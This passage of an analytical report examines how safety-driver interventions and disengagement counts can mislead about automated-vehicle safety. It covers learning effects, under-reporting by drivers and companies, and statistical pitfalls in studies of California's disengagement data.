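| 500 to 800 km | 16 | 4,665 km | 192 hours | 23.1 km/h |

Hans and Adamy sorted the 183 interventions by the remote driver's mistake:

| Remote driver's mistake | Interventions | Share |
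|---|---|---|
| Did not react in time to another road user or an obstacle | 69 | 37.7% |
| Was leaving the lane | 41 | 22.4% |
| Braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light | 35 | 19.1% |
| Did not stop in time as a light changed to red | 14 | 7.7% |
| Other | 24 | 13.1% |

Many of these mistakes were typical of somebody driving through a screen. Drivers with less than 200 km of experience braked too late in 27 cases. In 25 of them, the driver had seen the sign or light and called it out, but did not brake well enough. Hans and Adamy suspected that this was partly because the drivers lacked physical feedback. Lane departures were to the left in 78% of cases and often happened at walking pace in a turn. Mistakes at changing traffic lights had more to do with judgement and speed, and 9 of the 14 happened above 19 mph.

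Hans and Adamy plotted interventions per 100 km against each remote driver's accumulated distance. The rate fell steeply over the first 400 km, about 20 hours of driving at these speeds, and levelled off between 400 and 500 km. The 90% confidence band was wide at the start and narrowed later, probably because the drivers began with quite different abilities and became more alike.

In chi-square tests, which compare observed counts with those expected if the groups were alike, the drivers' first 200 km differed significantly from both the 200–500 km stretch (χ² = 21.70, p = 0.006) and the 500–800 km stretch (χ² = 19.61, p = 0.012). The two later stretches did not differ significantly from each other (χ² = 5.70, p = 0.681).

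These tests may not show quite what Hans and Adamy concluded. The p-values match a test with eight degrees of freedom, which would result from comparing nine types of intervention at two levels, although the paper defines only six types. Such a test is normally used to check whether the mix of mistakes differs between levels, and it can miss a change in the overall rate.

The fall in the rate is clear without the tests, however. In the three largest categories, drivers with less than 200 km of experience made 110 of the 145 mistakes in 29% of the total distance. That is one every 38 km, compared with one every 290 km later. Even if all 38 remaining interventions had happened after the first 200 km, the early rate would still be 3.7 times as high as the later one.

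The plateau is less certain. Failures to react in time to other road users or obstacles fell from 15 between 200 and 500 km to 5 between 500 and 800 km, or from one every 366 km to one every 933 km. A difference of that size could just about be due to chance, but it could also reflect continued learning. With so few events, a non-significant result is weak evidence that improvement has stopped.

### Whose learning was it?

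Hans and Adamy sorted the data by how far the remote driver had driven to measure that driver's learning. They did not measure how experienced the safety drivers were, or whether the safety drivers' own standards changed over the 16 months.

Weaker remote drivers leaving the study could explain part of the fall, but probably not all of it. Only 18 of the 25 contributed data beyond 200 km and only 16 beyond 500 km. Hans and Adamy don't explain why, and some may have started too late to drive further before the study ended. If the 18 who continued had made mistakes at the later, lower rate from the beginning, the other seven would have had to make about 100 of the 110 early mistakes. Those seven drove at most about 1,400 km in total, so they would have needed rescuing every 14 km or less on average. Dropout could still make the curve steeper than any individual's learning, and a plot of only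 the 16 who stayed to the end would show by how much.

Changes in the safety drivers are harder to rule out. A safety driver who knows that the remote driver has 600 km of experience may wait a little longer before stepping in. Safety drivers also gain experience, and by the end of the study many may have become used to how remotely driven cars move. Either change would lower the number of interventions, just as better remote driving would.

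Safety drivers have a good deal of discretion over how far a car may stray from its lane, but less over whether it stops at a stop sign. Interventions for braking too late at a sign or light, at speeds above 6 mph, fell from one every 165 km in the first 200 km to one every 1,270 km afterwards, a factor of about 8. This fall is hard to attribute to more relaxed safety drivers, so the remote drivers almost certainly did improve. Interventions for leaving the lane in a slow turn fell further, from one every 197 km to one every 5,080 km, a factor of 26. Part of the difference could come from safety drivers who had grown more tolerant of wide turns, though the slow-turn figure after 200 km is based on only two events.

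The remote drivers' experience also increased with calendar time, so if Vay improved its cameras, controls or routes during those 16 months, some of the benefit would look like driver learning.

The study excluded interventions caused by technical failures or other road users, so the curve doesn't show how often safety drivers took over in total. If the excluded cases stayed as frequent as before, the total fell less steeply than the curve. The study also included only takeovers that its authors considered appropriate, so its data would contain little evidence of safety drivers learning to avoid unnecessary ones.

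The 400 km figure should not be applied to the safety drivers of automated cars, because a remote driver gains skill with every kilometre, while an automated driving system normally changes only when its developer updates it. If interventions in an automated test fleet fell steeply and then levelled off between two updates, the likely cause would be a change in the safety drivers or the driving conditions.

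### When the car learns from the driver

Interventions can also become rarer because the system adapts to the person supervising it. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested this with 43 regular users of driver assistance in a moving-base simulator. The assistant controlled speed but not steering, like the one in the earlier Porsche field study. Participants repeatedly drove the same 4.5 km of rural road, first with a standard version that always kept to the speed limit and then with an adaptive one.

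The adaptive version used each drive's interventions to change its speed on the next. When a driver had pressed a pedal, the software shifted the start of the correction earlier, by up to three seconds, because people react late. It then averaged the result with its own plan, because people also tend to overcorrect, and smoothed the curve:

new speed = (system's planned speed + driver's adjusted speed) / 2

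If the system planned 60 km/h at some point and the driver held 80, the system would use about 70 on the next drive. If the driver held 80 again, it would use 75 on the drive after that. When a driver changed the set speed with the lever, the software copied the change.

Set-speed interventions were in effect for 39.8% of driving time with the standard version and 12.4% with the adaptive one. The share for pedal interventions fell from 22.3% to 12.0%. Of the 43 participants, 40 rated the adaptive version's choice of speed higher.

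Part of the set-speed reduction comes from how Schwager and colleagues counted interventions. With the standard version, a driver who wanted to drive at 105 km/h on a straight with a 100 km/h limit had to set that speed again on every drive, and the whole stretch counted as time under intervention. The adaptive version remembered the setting, and only new changes counted. The car would then drive the same straight at 105 km/h with no intervention recorded, although the driver's preference had not changed.

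The order of the drives may also have contributed. Everyone used the standard version first, because the adaptive version had to learn from their interventions. Before using the adaptive version, they had already driven the road at least five times, including two practice drives, and may have become less inclined to intervene. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

In this study, fewer interventions therefore mean that the car drove more as the driver preferred. The study does not show that the car became safer, because the researchers measured satisfaction and intervention time but not safety. The simulated route also included only situations that the assistant was designed for, so drivers never had to intervene to correct a dangerous failure. Risk may have risen, because the adaptive version could exceed the speed limit if the driver had done so before. It also learned from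 accidental interventions, which drivers found irritating to undo. Several participants preferred the standard version overall because the adaptive one did not explain why it was driving above or below the displayed speed.

A developer that trains its software on safety drivers' takeovers could run into the same problem, since drivers take over sometimes to correct a fault and sometimes because they prefer to drive differently. Schwager and colleagues suggest classifying interventions automatically and learning only from those that a driver repeats consistently over several drives. That should remove accidental interventions and those caused by a passing mood, but it would not remove habits such as speeding on the same straight every morning.

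## Do operators and companies hide or under-report situations?

Learning from takeovers depends on safety drivers taking over when they should and describing the event honestly. A driver can deliberately let the car carry on, take over but falsely give a harmless reason, or not report a near miss that ended without a takeover. The company can also leave events out of the figures it publishes. All of this is under-reporting, whether the cause is intent, habit or the counting rules, because a forgotten near miss leaves the same gap in the data as a hidden one.

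Test drivers in the US and China have described pressure to delay takeovers, and one company has admitted giving a US regulator a false report about a crash. But nobody seems to have measured how often safety drivers or their employers conceal anything.

### What automatic recording prevents

A driver can't easily hide that a takeover happened. Of the 26 safety drivers in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, 23 worked with systems that switched off as soon as the driver took control. This switch-off leaves a mode change in the log. Automatic recording helps much less with the other gaps.

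| What goes wrong | What the recording preserves | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The driver holds back a needed takeover | The car's movements and what its sensors detected | Whether the driver chose to wait or had not noticed the danger |
| The driver takes over but gives a harmless reason | The takeover, its time and the car's movements | The driver's real reason |
| Nobody notes a near miss without a takeover | The same data, until somebody deletes the file | Whether anyone will ever look for the event |
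| The company filters events before publication | The full internal log | What the company left out, unless outsiders can see that log |

An operator can easily log a harmless reason for an intervention. An Uber operator who had looked away and braked at the last moment, for example, could have tapped "Autonomy" on the tablet instead of "Critical". Somebody would have had to compare the recording with the label to notice.

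In the best-documented case of a safety driver's account conflicting with the data, the Tempe driver said she had been using the car's tablet. The NTSB discovered the conflict because it was investigating a death. No study seems to have compared drivers' stated reasons for intervening with recordings from routine drives, so nobody knows how often the two disagree.

### Project Rodeo

The most detailed accounts of delayed takeovers are about Tesla. In October 2024 Business Insider described Project Rodeo, a group of test drivers whose job was to push the company's driver-assistance software to its limits on public roads. Business Insider interviewed nine current and former drivers and three engineers, most of them anonymous.

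A "critical intervention" team let the software handle the whole drive and stepped in only to prevent a collision, according to *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* (Braga, 2024), which summarises the investigation. Their cars ran red lights, crossed double yellow lines and broke speed limits. Drivers on other teams also felt pressure to let risky situations continue, because supervisors told them they had taken over too soon and they feared for their jobs.

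John Bernal, a former test driver, said he was trained to "wait until the wheels touched the white line" before braking. Another former tester recalled a car lunging at a cyclist. He braked when it was within three feet (0.9 metres) of the cyclist, who jumped off his bike in terror. The trainer called the late reaction "perfect".

These are witness accounts, and people who talk to a reporter about their employer may not be typical of its staff. But both drivers and engineers described the same practice, so it is hard to dismiss as one person's grievance. None of the interviewees had been in a crash involving the software. Braga includes remarks from Waymo and Cruise about their own testing but no response from Tesla.

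The engineers wanted the failures on record, so most of this was not concealment. One former engineer explained that when drivers intervene too early, the team never sees the decision it wants to understand. Suppose a car drifts towards the line 100 times and would correct itself within two seconds 70 of those times. A driver who takes over at once logs 100 takeovers, and nobody learns which drifts were harmless. A driver who waits two seconds logs only 30, and the engineers get 70 recordings of the car correcting itself and 30 of it failing to.

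The number of takeovers falls by 70% even though the software is the same, and each remaining takeover happens with less room to spare. At 30 mph, a car covers about 27 metres in two seconds.

Waiting also makes it more likely that the driver will act too late. In his 2018 essay *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, Brad Templeton proposes estimating how often a safety driver misses an incident and combining that with how often the car needs help. If a car needs help every 13 miles, the figure reported for Uber, and its driver misses one such situation in 1,000, an uncorrected failure will occur every 13,000 miles on average. If pressure to wait raises the driver's misses to one in 100, that distance falls to 1,300 miles.

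For every 1,000 situations that needed a takeover, the log would then contain 990 timely takeovers instead of 999. Uncorrected failures would be ten times as common, but the intervention count would have fallen by less than 1%. (The miss rates are illustrative, since nobody has published real ones for a test fleet.)

A developer can therefore have good reasons to ask for late takeovers, but it should be able to state in advance how late is too late. It can also stage many of the same situations on a closed track, without involving people who, like the cyclist, have not agreed to take part in a test.

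TechSpot, summarising a Reuters investigation, describes a Utah office where hundreds of workers labelled footage from Tesla cars running Full Self-Driving. Former employees said the clips often showed missed hazards and last-second interventions by drivers. The clips may show only the worst moments, so they can't provide a failure rate, but they suggest that Tesla recorded these events and that many of its staff saw them. The public did not see them, because California's reporting duty did not cover driver assistance.

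### Employers' instructions and fear of blame

Chu and colleagues report that employers commonly judged the Chinese safety drivers on mileage, working hours and accident rate, and took accidents most seriously. Eight of the 26 drivers said that an accident could bring punishment or dismissal. That gives drivers a strong reason to take over early, so judging them on accidents probably leads to unnecessary takeovers more than missing ones. Judging them on mileage could discourage takeovers if takeovers slow a test down or if only automated miles count towards a target.

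Drivers can be blamed for a crash whether or not they took over. One interviewee explained that drivers who had taken over might share responsibility, while those who had not had failed to do their job. Some companies accepted full responsibility for a collision if nobody had interfered with the automation, which in theory rewards drivers for doing nothing. Drivers who discussed this said they would take over anyway, even when it was too late to help, though one added, "I don't know what the rest of my colleagues think."

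In calm situations, most drivers followed their employer's guidance on how readily to take over, but in emergencies they ignored it. If that is typical, discouraging takeovers mostly keeps mild events out of the log, while serious ones still appear. This may not hold everywhere, since one Tesla driver waited until the car was three feet from a cyclist before taking over.

One of the Chinese drivers, under no pressure from his employer, occasionally let the car continue when it behaved strangely and no other cars were around, because he was curious what it would do. "Obviously, I shouldn't do that," he said. He did this knowing that the system might be recording him, and probably only a search for the car's odd behaviour would reveal what he had done.

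Drivers may also have a reason to take over too often. One driver wanted the technology to improve because that would make the work easier, but said "I don't want it to develop very well", because a car that needed no supervision would end the job. No driver told the interviewers that they had acted on such a motive, but few people would admit to it. Interviews with 26 volunteers can show that the motive exists, but not how common it is.

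Demonstrations probably also put pressure on drivers not to take over. The British minibus drivers took over earlier when they had passengers, but a driver with investors on board might wait longer, because a takeover would spoil the impression that the vehicle can drive itself. This is only an inference, as there seem to be no published comparisons of takeover rates on demonstration and ordinary rides.

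### Near misses that nobody writes down

A near miss without a takeover is the easiest event to overlook, because the log contains no mode change to search for and the driver may not report it. Reporting it may mean admitting to having done nothing, whereas a driver can present a takeover as doing the job well, so fear of blame discourages this kind of report more than any other.

Writing a report also takes effort, and drivers may doubt that it is worthwhile. One driver in *Work with AI and Work for AI* had reported a problem at the same intersection several times, but the car kept making the mistake and he felt that nobody wanted to pay attention to him. Another worried about being mistaken because he was not an engineer, so he waited until he was certain before sharing his ideas about what was wrong with the car. A developer that relied on these drivers' notes would have learned of some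 problems late or not at all, even though the drivers weren't hiding anything.

A supervisor who talks to drivers after a shift could recover some of these events, but a lawsuit against Tesla alleges that one of its test fleets had too few supervisors. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing* reports that Javier Medrano, who ran the company's test fleet in Houston, filed a wrongful-termination complaint in federal court. According to The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston*, he says he was the only manager for 38 vehicle operators across three shifts, although Tesla's own baseline of 15 operators per manager would have required three managers.

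Medrano also says he once answered a call about a crash while asleep, and that when he asked for help, human resources told him to put his phone on "Do Not Disturb". *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* (Campbell, 2026) describes the suit as accusing Tesla of overextending its safety operators. These are one party's allegations, and they concern staffing, not false records. If they are true, though, it is hard to see how one person could have followed up near misses that the operators had not reported themselves.

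Some near misses go unreported because nobody recognises them. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025) collected 277 clips that drivers had posted online, each showing a "micro accident", such as an abrupt stop, a wrong lane change or weaving within a lane. The researchers then asked more than 400 people to watch clips and judge the risk. Two-thirds did not recognise the risk before the micro accident happened.

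This result was measured on people watching a screen, who could not feel the car move or look around. In some clips there may have been little to notice beforehand. Safety drivers are trained and would probably do better. Xiang and colleagues also chose clips in which something did go wrong, so the result doesn't measure how often near misses occur. Still, even an honest driver with a generous employer won't write a note about a risk they never noticed.

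Injury records include some events that a takeover log can miss. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, cites data that TechCrunch obtained from the US workplace safety regulator. In 2024 and 2025, test drivers at Waymo and Zoox suffered at least 24 injuries from sudden braking or swerving. One driver missed 175 days of work after a Waymo car braked hard for children in its path. If a car brakes violently but stays in automated mode, there is no disengagement to report, even if the test driver is injured.

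The injury data are official records, so they are stronger evidence than recollections, although Richman reports them second-hand. They don't show that either company left out a disengagement it should have reported. Checking that would require matching each injury to the vehicle's log. Injured drivers have reasons to file a report, such as medical bills and lost pay, that don't apply to a near miss. If milder jolts are more common than injuries, as seems likely, most of them would appear in neither record.

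### How much could be missing?

In other workplaces, reporting that depends on staff can miss most incidents. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services compared hospitals' incident reports with events that physicians had found by reviewing patients' medical records. Staff had not reported 86% of the events in which care had harmed a patient, partly because they did not realise that an event counted as harm. A gap this large can therefore arise without anyone hiding anything.

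Multiplying takeover counts by seven would be a mistake, because vehicles log takeovers automatically, whereas hospital staff have to decide to file a report. The comparison is closer for near misses without a takeover, which someone also has to choose to record. Even so, the share reported could be higher or lower than in hospitals. Safety drivers might report more, because spotting the car's mistakes is their main task, while nurses and doctors have patients to treat. But the hospital figure covers events that harmed someone, and a near miss, which harms nobody, is easier to forget.

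### What companies leave out

A company can also remove interventions from the record after its drivers have logged them. Much of this filtering is legitimate, such as leaving out the routine switches to manual driving that California's old definition excluded. But the same step allows a company to drop embarrassing events unnoticed.

The clearest official finding against a company is about a false crash report from Cruise. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, Cruise sent the federal road safety regulator a report that left out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to US prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The car had no safety driver, so the case isn't evidence about takeovers, but it does show that a company with a great deal to lose filed a false report about a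 serious event that several people had witnessed and the car's cameras had recorded.

The law firm Fenwick writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* that reporting even one accident with substantial damage or harm has substantial repercussions for a company, and possibly for the whole industry. This explains part of the motive to under-report. A single disengagement has much smaller repercussions, so companies should be less tempted to leave one out. But leaving one out is also much easier, because there is usually no victim or police officer to contradict the company.

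Companies can also report more than ordinary drivers do. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, presumably because companies have to report small bumps that most people never would. Without that restriction, Waymo would have looked more dangerous because it reports more thoroughly. A company that reports more of its disengagements can look more dangerous for the same reason.

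### Does publishing the count discourage takeovers?

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that publishing disengagement counts makes testing more dangerous. Because developers are secretive, the published rate becomes outsiders' only measure of progress. The press ranks companies by it, and investors may consider it when a company next needs money. A company that tells its safety drivers to take over at the slightest doubt then looks worse than one that tells them to be more lenient with the car. Even without ordering anything improper, managers who want a better figure may persuade themselves that borderline cases are safe enough.

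Koopman illustrates this with a car that runs a red light late at night. The safety driver knows that the company wants good numbers, sees no other traffic and lets the car go through. The log contains no disengagement, although the software has made a serious mistake. Koopman adds that if a company counts only takeovers that a simulation predicts would have ended in a collision, it can leave out a case in which the car would have missed a pedestrian by an inch.

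He presents both cases as hypothetical and does not accuse any company of manipulating the figures. He also objects that the count penalises companies for testing in harder conditions, such as rain, which gives them a reason to choose easier ones.

Templeton reached a similar view. He wrote in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* that the reports pushed companies to do things that might be unsafe. In *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, he said it was hard to find a metric that companies would not try to fudge or take risks to improve. He wanted companies to be able to tell their drivers to "disengage if anything seems at all scary" without hurting their ranking. Chris Urmson similarly worried that safety drivers might hesitate to intervene.

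The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that publication has this effect. Tesla did not have to publish the takeovers in Project Rodeo, so the wish for a good public figure can't easily explain why supervisors wanted drivers to take over late. The engineers' wish for data explains it better. The Chinese company that wanted its drivers to be less sensitive to takeovers was also after better data, and the common appraisal criteria that Chu and colleagues list for the Chinese drivers do not include the number of takeovers.

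Templeton criticised the metric, but he also wrote that the safety driver system was working very well in California and that accidents were extremely rare. That is a reason to doubt that dangerous delays were widespread there, because there should have been more crashes if many drivers had held back in dangerous situations to make the metric look better. A low crash rate is weaker evidence about mild cases like the empty junction at night, where a driver can let a mistake pass many times before anyone gets hurt.

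Developers also need accurate logs for their own work. An engineer can't fix a red-light error that nobody recorded, and a company that removes its safety drivers because of flattering data risks a crash that could end its business. That gives the company a good reason to keep a full internal record, but not to publish it. A driver or test manager may have less reason than the company to record faults, if a good figure this quarter matters more to them than a fault that another team will have to fix next year.

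California's decision to drop disengagement reports in April 2026 offers a test of Koopman's argument. If publication discouraged takeovers, safety drivers' takeover rates there should have risen on unchanged routes and software versions, but only the companies have those figures.

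## How far can an intervention count mislead about safety?

A published intervention count combines the car's faults, the drivers' readiness to take over and the company's reporting habits in one number. Nobody seems to have measured how much each contributes in a real fleet, but a simple model shows how large the human part could be. For every 1,000 km in automated mode, let:

- f = the number of dangerous system failures
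- g = the number of harmless situations that look dangerous to the driver
- h = the chance that the driver takes over in time when the system fails dangerously
- a = the chance that the driver takes over in a harmless situation
- r = the chance that a takeover ends up in the reported figures

The driver then makes hf needed takeovers and ag unnecessary ones, which gives:

- reported rate = r(hf + ag)
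- missed dangers = (1 − h)f

The table compares a new driver with an experienced one, in the same car on the same roads. The first five rows are invented for illustration.

| Per 1,000 km | New driver | Experienced driver |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures (f) | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless situations that look dangerous (g) | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of taking over when needed (h) | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Chance of taking over when not needed (a) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
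| Chance that a takeover is reported (r) | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Needed takeovers (hf) | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Unnecessary takeovers (ag) | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| **Reported rate** | **7.5** | **2.2** |
| **Missed dangers** | **0.1** | **0.2** |

The reported rate falls by 70% even though the car is the same and twice as many dangers go uncorrected. If the three human values change one at a time, in the order a, r, h, the drop in unnecessary takeovers accounts for about 90% of the fall and weaker reporting for about 8%. The loss of attention, the change that makes the fleet more dangerous, accounts for less than 2%.

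A real improvement in the car can have a much smaller effect on the count. If the developer halved dangerous failures and the new driver's habits stayed the same, the reported rate would fall only from 7.5 to 6.6. The count can also fall while the car gets worse. If dangerous failures doubled to 4 while the driver gained experience, the reported rate would still drop by half, to 3.7, and missed dangers would quadruple to 0.4.

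The example is deliberately extreme. Three-quarters of the new driver's takeovers are unnecessary, compared with a fifth in Munich, and a driver who makes few unnecessary takeovers can't lower the count much by avoiding them. The fall in *a* from 0.30 to 0.05 is a guess, because the evidence that operators adapt comes mostly from interviews. The model also assumes that companies report needed and unnecessary takeovers equally often, which may not be true.

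Experienced drivers also take manual control before places where they expect trouble. Suppose a share k of both kinds of situation arises at such places, and the driver makes p planned takeovers per 1,000 km to avoid them. Then:

- reported rate = r[(1 − k)(hf + ag) + cp]

Here c is 1 if the rules count planned takeovers and 0 if they don't. With k = 0.5 and p = 5, the experienced driver's reported rate is 1.1 if planned takeovers don't count and 5.1 if they do. Missed dangers fall back to 0.1, so people around the car are safer than before. But the software is no better, and without a driver the car would still fail dangerously twice every 1,000 km.

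### Why the count alone cannot give the failure rate

The basic formula has five unknowns, and the public sees only the reported rate. Even someone who knew the experienced driver's h, a and r exactly could not work out f. With those values, a reported rate of 2.24 could come from one dangerous failure and 38 harmless situations, two failures and 20 harmless situations, or three failures and two harmless situations.

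The count does set an upper limit on f if h and r are known. The number of unnecessary takeovers can't be negative, so f is at most the reported rate divided by rh. For the experienced driver that is 2.24 / (0.80 × 0.90), or 3.1 dangerous failures per 1,000 km. But the limit rises to 5.6 if the driver catches only half the dangerous failures, and a log of takeovers doesn't show how many the driver missed.

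Some analysts avoid the problem by assuming a fixed ratio between disengagements and accidents. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) equates one Waymo disengagement every 60,000 miles with one potential accident every 750,000 to 3 million miles, which implies that between one in 12 and one in 50 disengagements would have been an accident. The 60,000-mile figure is about three times the 19,234 miles per disengagement that Waymo's last California report implies. The ratio is also unlikely to be stable. In the example above, 24% of the new driver's takeovers prevent something dangerous, compared with 64% of the experienced driver's. An analyst who applied the new driver's ratio to the experienced driver's takeovers would conclude that the car had become much safer.

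### Chance, easier roads and new software

Small counts are also uncertain because of chance. If disengagements occur independently and at a constant rate, Munich's 30 disengagements in 236 km give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.086 to 0.181 per km. The car might therefore average one disengagement every 5.5 to 11.7 km.

Small samples can also produce differences by chance. When Seegert and colleagues split their data by time of day, the rate ranged from 1.5 to 10.6 disengagements per hour of driving. They found no significant effect of time of day, and with limited driving in each time slot, chance could easily produce such a spread. A team that had installed new software between two of those slots might have wrongly attributed the difference to the software.

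By the usual statistical standards, a test team would need to drive far enough to record roughly 50 disengagements before a software change, and the same distance after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had halved. At Munich's rate, that distance is about 390 km before the change and 390 km after it. Detecting a 20% fall at the same rate would take about 2,800 km each time. At Waymo's latest rate, detecting a halving would take nearly a million miles before the change and as many after it.

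More driving reduces the effect of chance but not the bias. If the new driver in the example covered a million kilometres, the reported rate would be accurate to within about 2%, and a statistical test would clearly show that it differed from the experienced driver's, but we still couldn't learn anything about the car from that difference. Similarly, chance cannot explain why Nuro's rate more than tripled, but we can conclude from this only that something changed.

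A change of route can change the intervention rate even if the software and driver stay the same. The Munich car's disengagements happened disproportionately at low speeds, near traffic lights and stationary objects, so a route with more motorway would probably have produced a lower rate. Suppose a car needs 0.20 takeovers per km in the city and 0.02 on the motorway. If half its distance is on the motorway, its overall rate is 0.11 per km. If the team raises that share to 80%, the rate falls to 0.056 per km.

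An outsider can't correct for this using California's reports. They give the type of road for each disengagement, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that they don't record which types of road the vehicles were driven on, so an outsider can't divide the disengagements on city streets by the miles driven there. The same work notes that testing a newly developed component is likely to give a different rate from testing a finished system.

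A downward trend also doesn't mean that every software update is an improvement. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue that trends are therefore least reliable for the most important prediction, how the version now on the road will perform. The latest update could have raised the failure rate sharply, and a forecast based on past data would not reflect this until failures occurred sooner than expected. If an update doubled Waymo's disengagement rate, the company would have to drive about 190,000 miles on the new version to have a good chance of noticing.

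*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to reuse some of the evidence gathered before a change instead of starting from zero. Its example is a car that has driven through a winter without failure and is now starting its first summer in the same city. The assessor states how confident they are that the failure probability is below a small bound in each season, and how confident they are that summer is no worse than winter. The method then searches all the prior beliefs that fit those statements and reports the least favourable result.

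In their numerical example, the assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter data, there is a guaranteed confidence of 84.4% that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

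These figures depend on the assessor's starting beliefs, and the method doesn't yet cover software updates. It also assumes that somebody can tell whether the system failed, which is often difficult with a safety driver on board.

### Do fewer disengagements mean fewer crashes?

Even a biased intervention count would be useful if it predicted crashes. California's data seem well suited to testing this, because companies had to report both interventions and crashes, but the best-known studies mostly address other questions.

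Dixit and colleagues looked at California's first reporting period, when six companies drove 460,097 miles in autonomous mode. They found a correlation of 0.73 between monthly accidents and monthly miles. For Google alone it was 0.49, which is not quite significant at the 5% level. The correlation between cumulative accidents and cumulative miles was 0.98, but two running totals that can only grow will almost always correlate strongly.

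These results show that cars that drive more have more accidents, but Dixit and colleagues did not test whether cars that disengage more have more accidents.

Their list of accidents suggests that the link would be weak. Nine of the ten accidents in the period involved Google cars. The automated car was stationary in seven, and the other party was at fault in all ten. When a car waiting at a junction is hit from behind, the safety driver has no failure to correct. In two of the ten, the driver had switched off autonomous mode moments before the impact.

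Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018), in *Autonomous vehicles’ disengagements*, used California's reports from 2014 to 2017 to examine how often disengagements occurred, how far cars drove between them and what triggered them. They also identified several shortcomings in the regulations. They didn't test whether the disengagement rate predicts crashes. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* reports 5,326 disengagements between September 2014 and January 2017, most of which did not lead to an accident.

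*Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements* (Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, 2020) covered 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes over 3.67 million miles, or one disengagement every 23 miles and one crash every 29,600. Even if every crash had involved a disengagement, fewer than one disengagement in 1,200 would have ended in a crash. That could mean that most takeovers were unnecessary or that safety drivers were good at preventing crashes, and the ratio can't distinguish between the two.

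In *Exploratory Investigation of Disengagements and Crashes in Autonomous Vehicles Under Mixed Traffic*, Khattak, Fontaine and Smith (2021) sorted events in California into disengagements with a crash, disengagements without a crash, and crashes without a disengagement. They used a nested logit model to estimate how various factors shift the odds between these outcomes. DEKRA, the German vehicle inspection company, reports in *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving* (2023) that the analysis included 770 disengagements and 124 crashes.

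DEKRA reports that software failures and the behaviour of other road users made a disengagement without a crash more likely, while factors related to the driver's decisions made one with a crash more likely. Cars disengaged less as the technology matured, with an estimated effect of 8%. Khattak, Fontaine and Smith concluded that disengagements are part of how automated vehicles stay safe, which is reasonable because a takeover can prevent a crash.

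However, their model can't show whether a high disengagement rate is a warning sign, because it has no category for uneventful driving. It compares one kind of event with another, which gives little information about how often either occurs per mile. The sample also contains one crash for every six disengagements, a far higher proportion than in the data of Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, so the 770 disengagements are probably a small selection. The finding about drivers' decisions is also hard to interpret, because poor decisions may cause crashes, but drivers may also have to make more decisions in situations that are already going wrong.

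*Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (Skokan and Mareček, 2025) gives the most optimistic reading of the trend. It combines reports from 12 companies for 2015 to 2022, covering 2,694 vehicles, 15.2 million km and 100,018 disengagements. The distance between disengagements grew by about 1,100 km a year, and Skokan and Mareček concluded that the systems were becoming less reliant on human takeovers.

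Apple filed 83,423 of the 100,018 disengagements, and about 71,900 of the total across all companies came from a single year. A combined trend therefore depends heavily on how much Apple was testing and what it chose to report. Some of the statistics are also unsound. For one cause of disengagement, Skokan and Mareček fitted a sixth-degree polynomial to the seven yearly counts from 2016 to 2022 and reported a perfect fit. Such a polynomial can pass exactly through any seven yearly counts, so the fit is no evidence of a trend.

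Skokan and Mareček acknowledge that they can't attribute the decline to better technology alone, because they don't know how the companies' reporting policies changed. They advise against judging reliability by disengagement figures alone. They also call for researchers to include collision data, which their own analysis lacked.

Statewide figures show how unsteady such trends can be. The yearly totals in Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban's *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (2025) give the following rates:

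| Year | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,888,593 | 18,344 | 157 |
| 2020 | 1,986,361 | 6,934 | 286 |
| 2021 | 4,091,517 | 4,709 | 869 |
| 2022 | 5,105,949 | 8,303 | 615 |

California's average distance between disengagements grew more than fivefold in two years and then shrank by 29%. Toyota's research institute, Apple and Mercedes-Benz together reported 61% of the disengagements in this dataset, while Waymo reported under 3%. If one of those three had stopped testing in the state, the average would have risen even if no car had improved.

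### Where the count works best

The count is most informative when a single fleet keeps the same routes, drivers and rules, and only the software changes. Then h, a and r should stay roughly constant, and a lower rate means the car gives its drivers fewer reasons to take over.

Even then, the reasons that disappear may be the harmless ones. If an update made the new driver's car brake more smoothly and halved the number of situations that only looked dangerous, passengers might have a better ride and the reported rate would fall from 7.5 to 4.7, but dangerous failures would be just as frequent.

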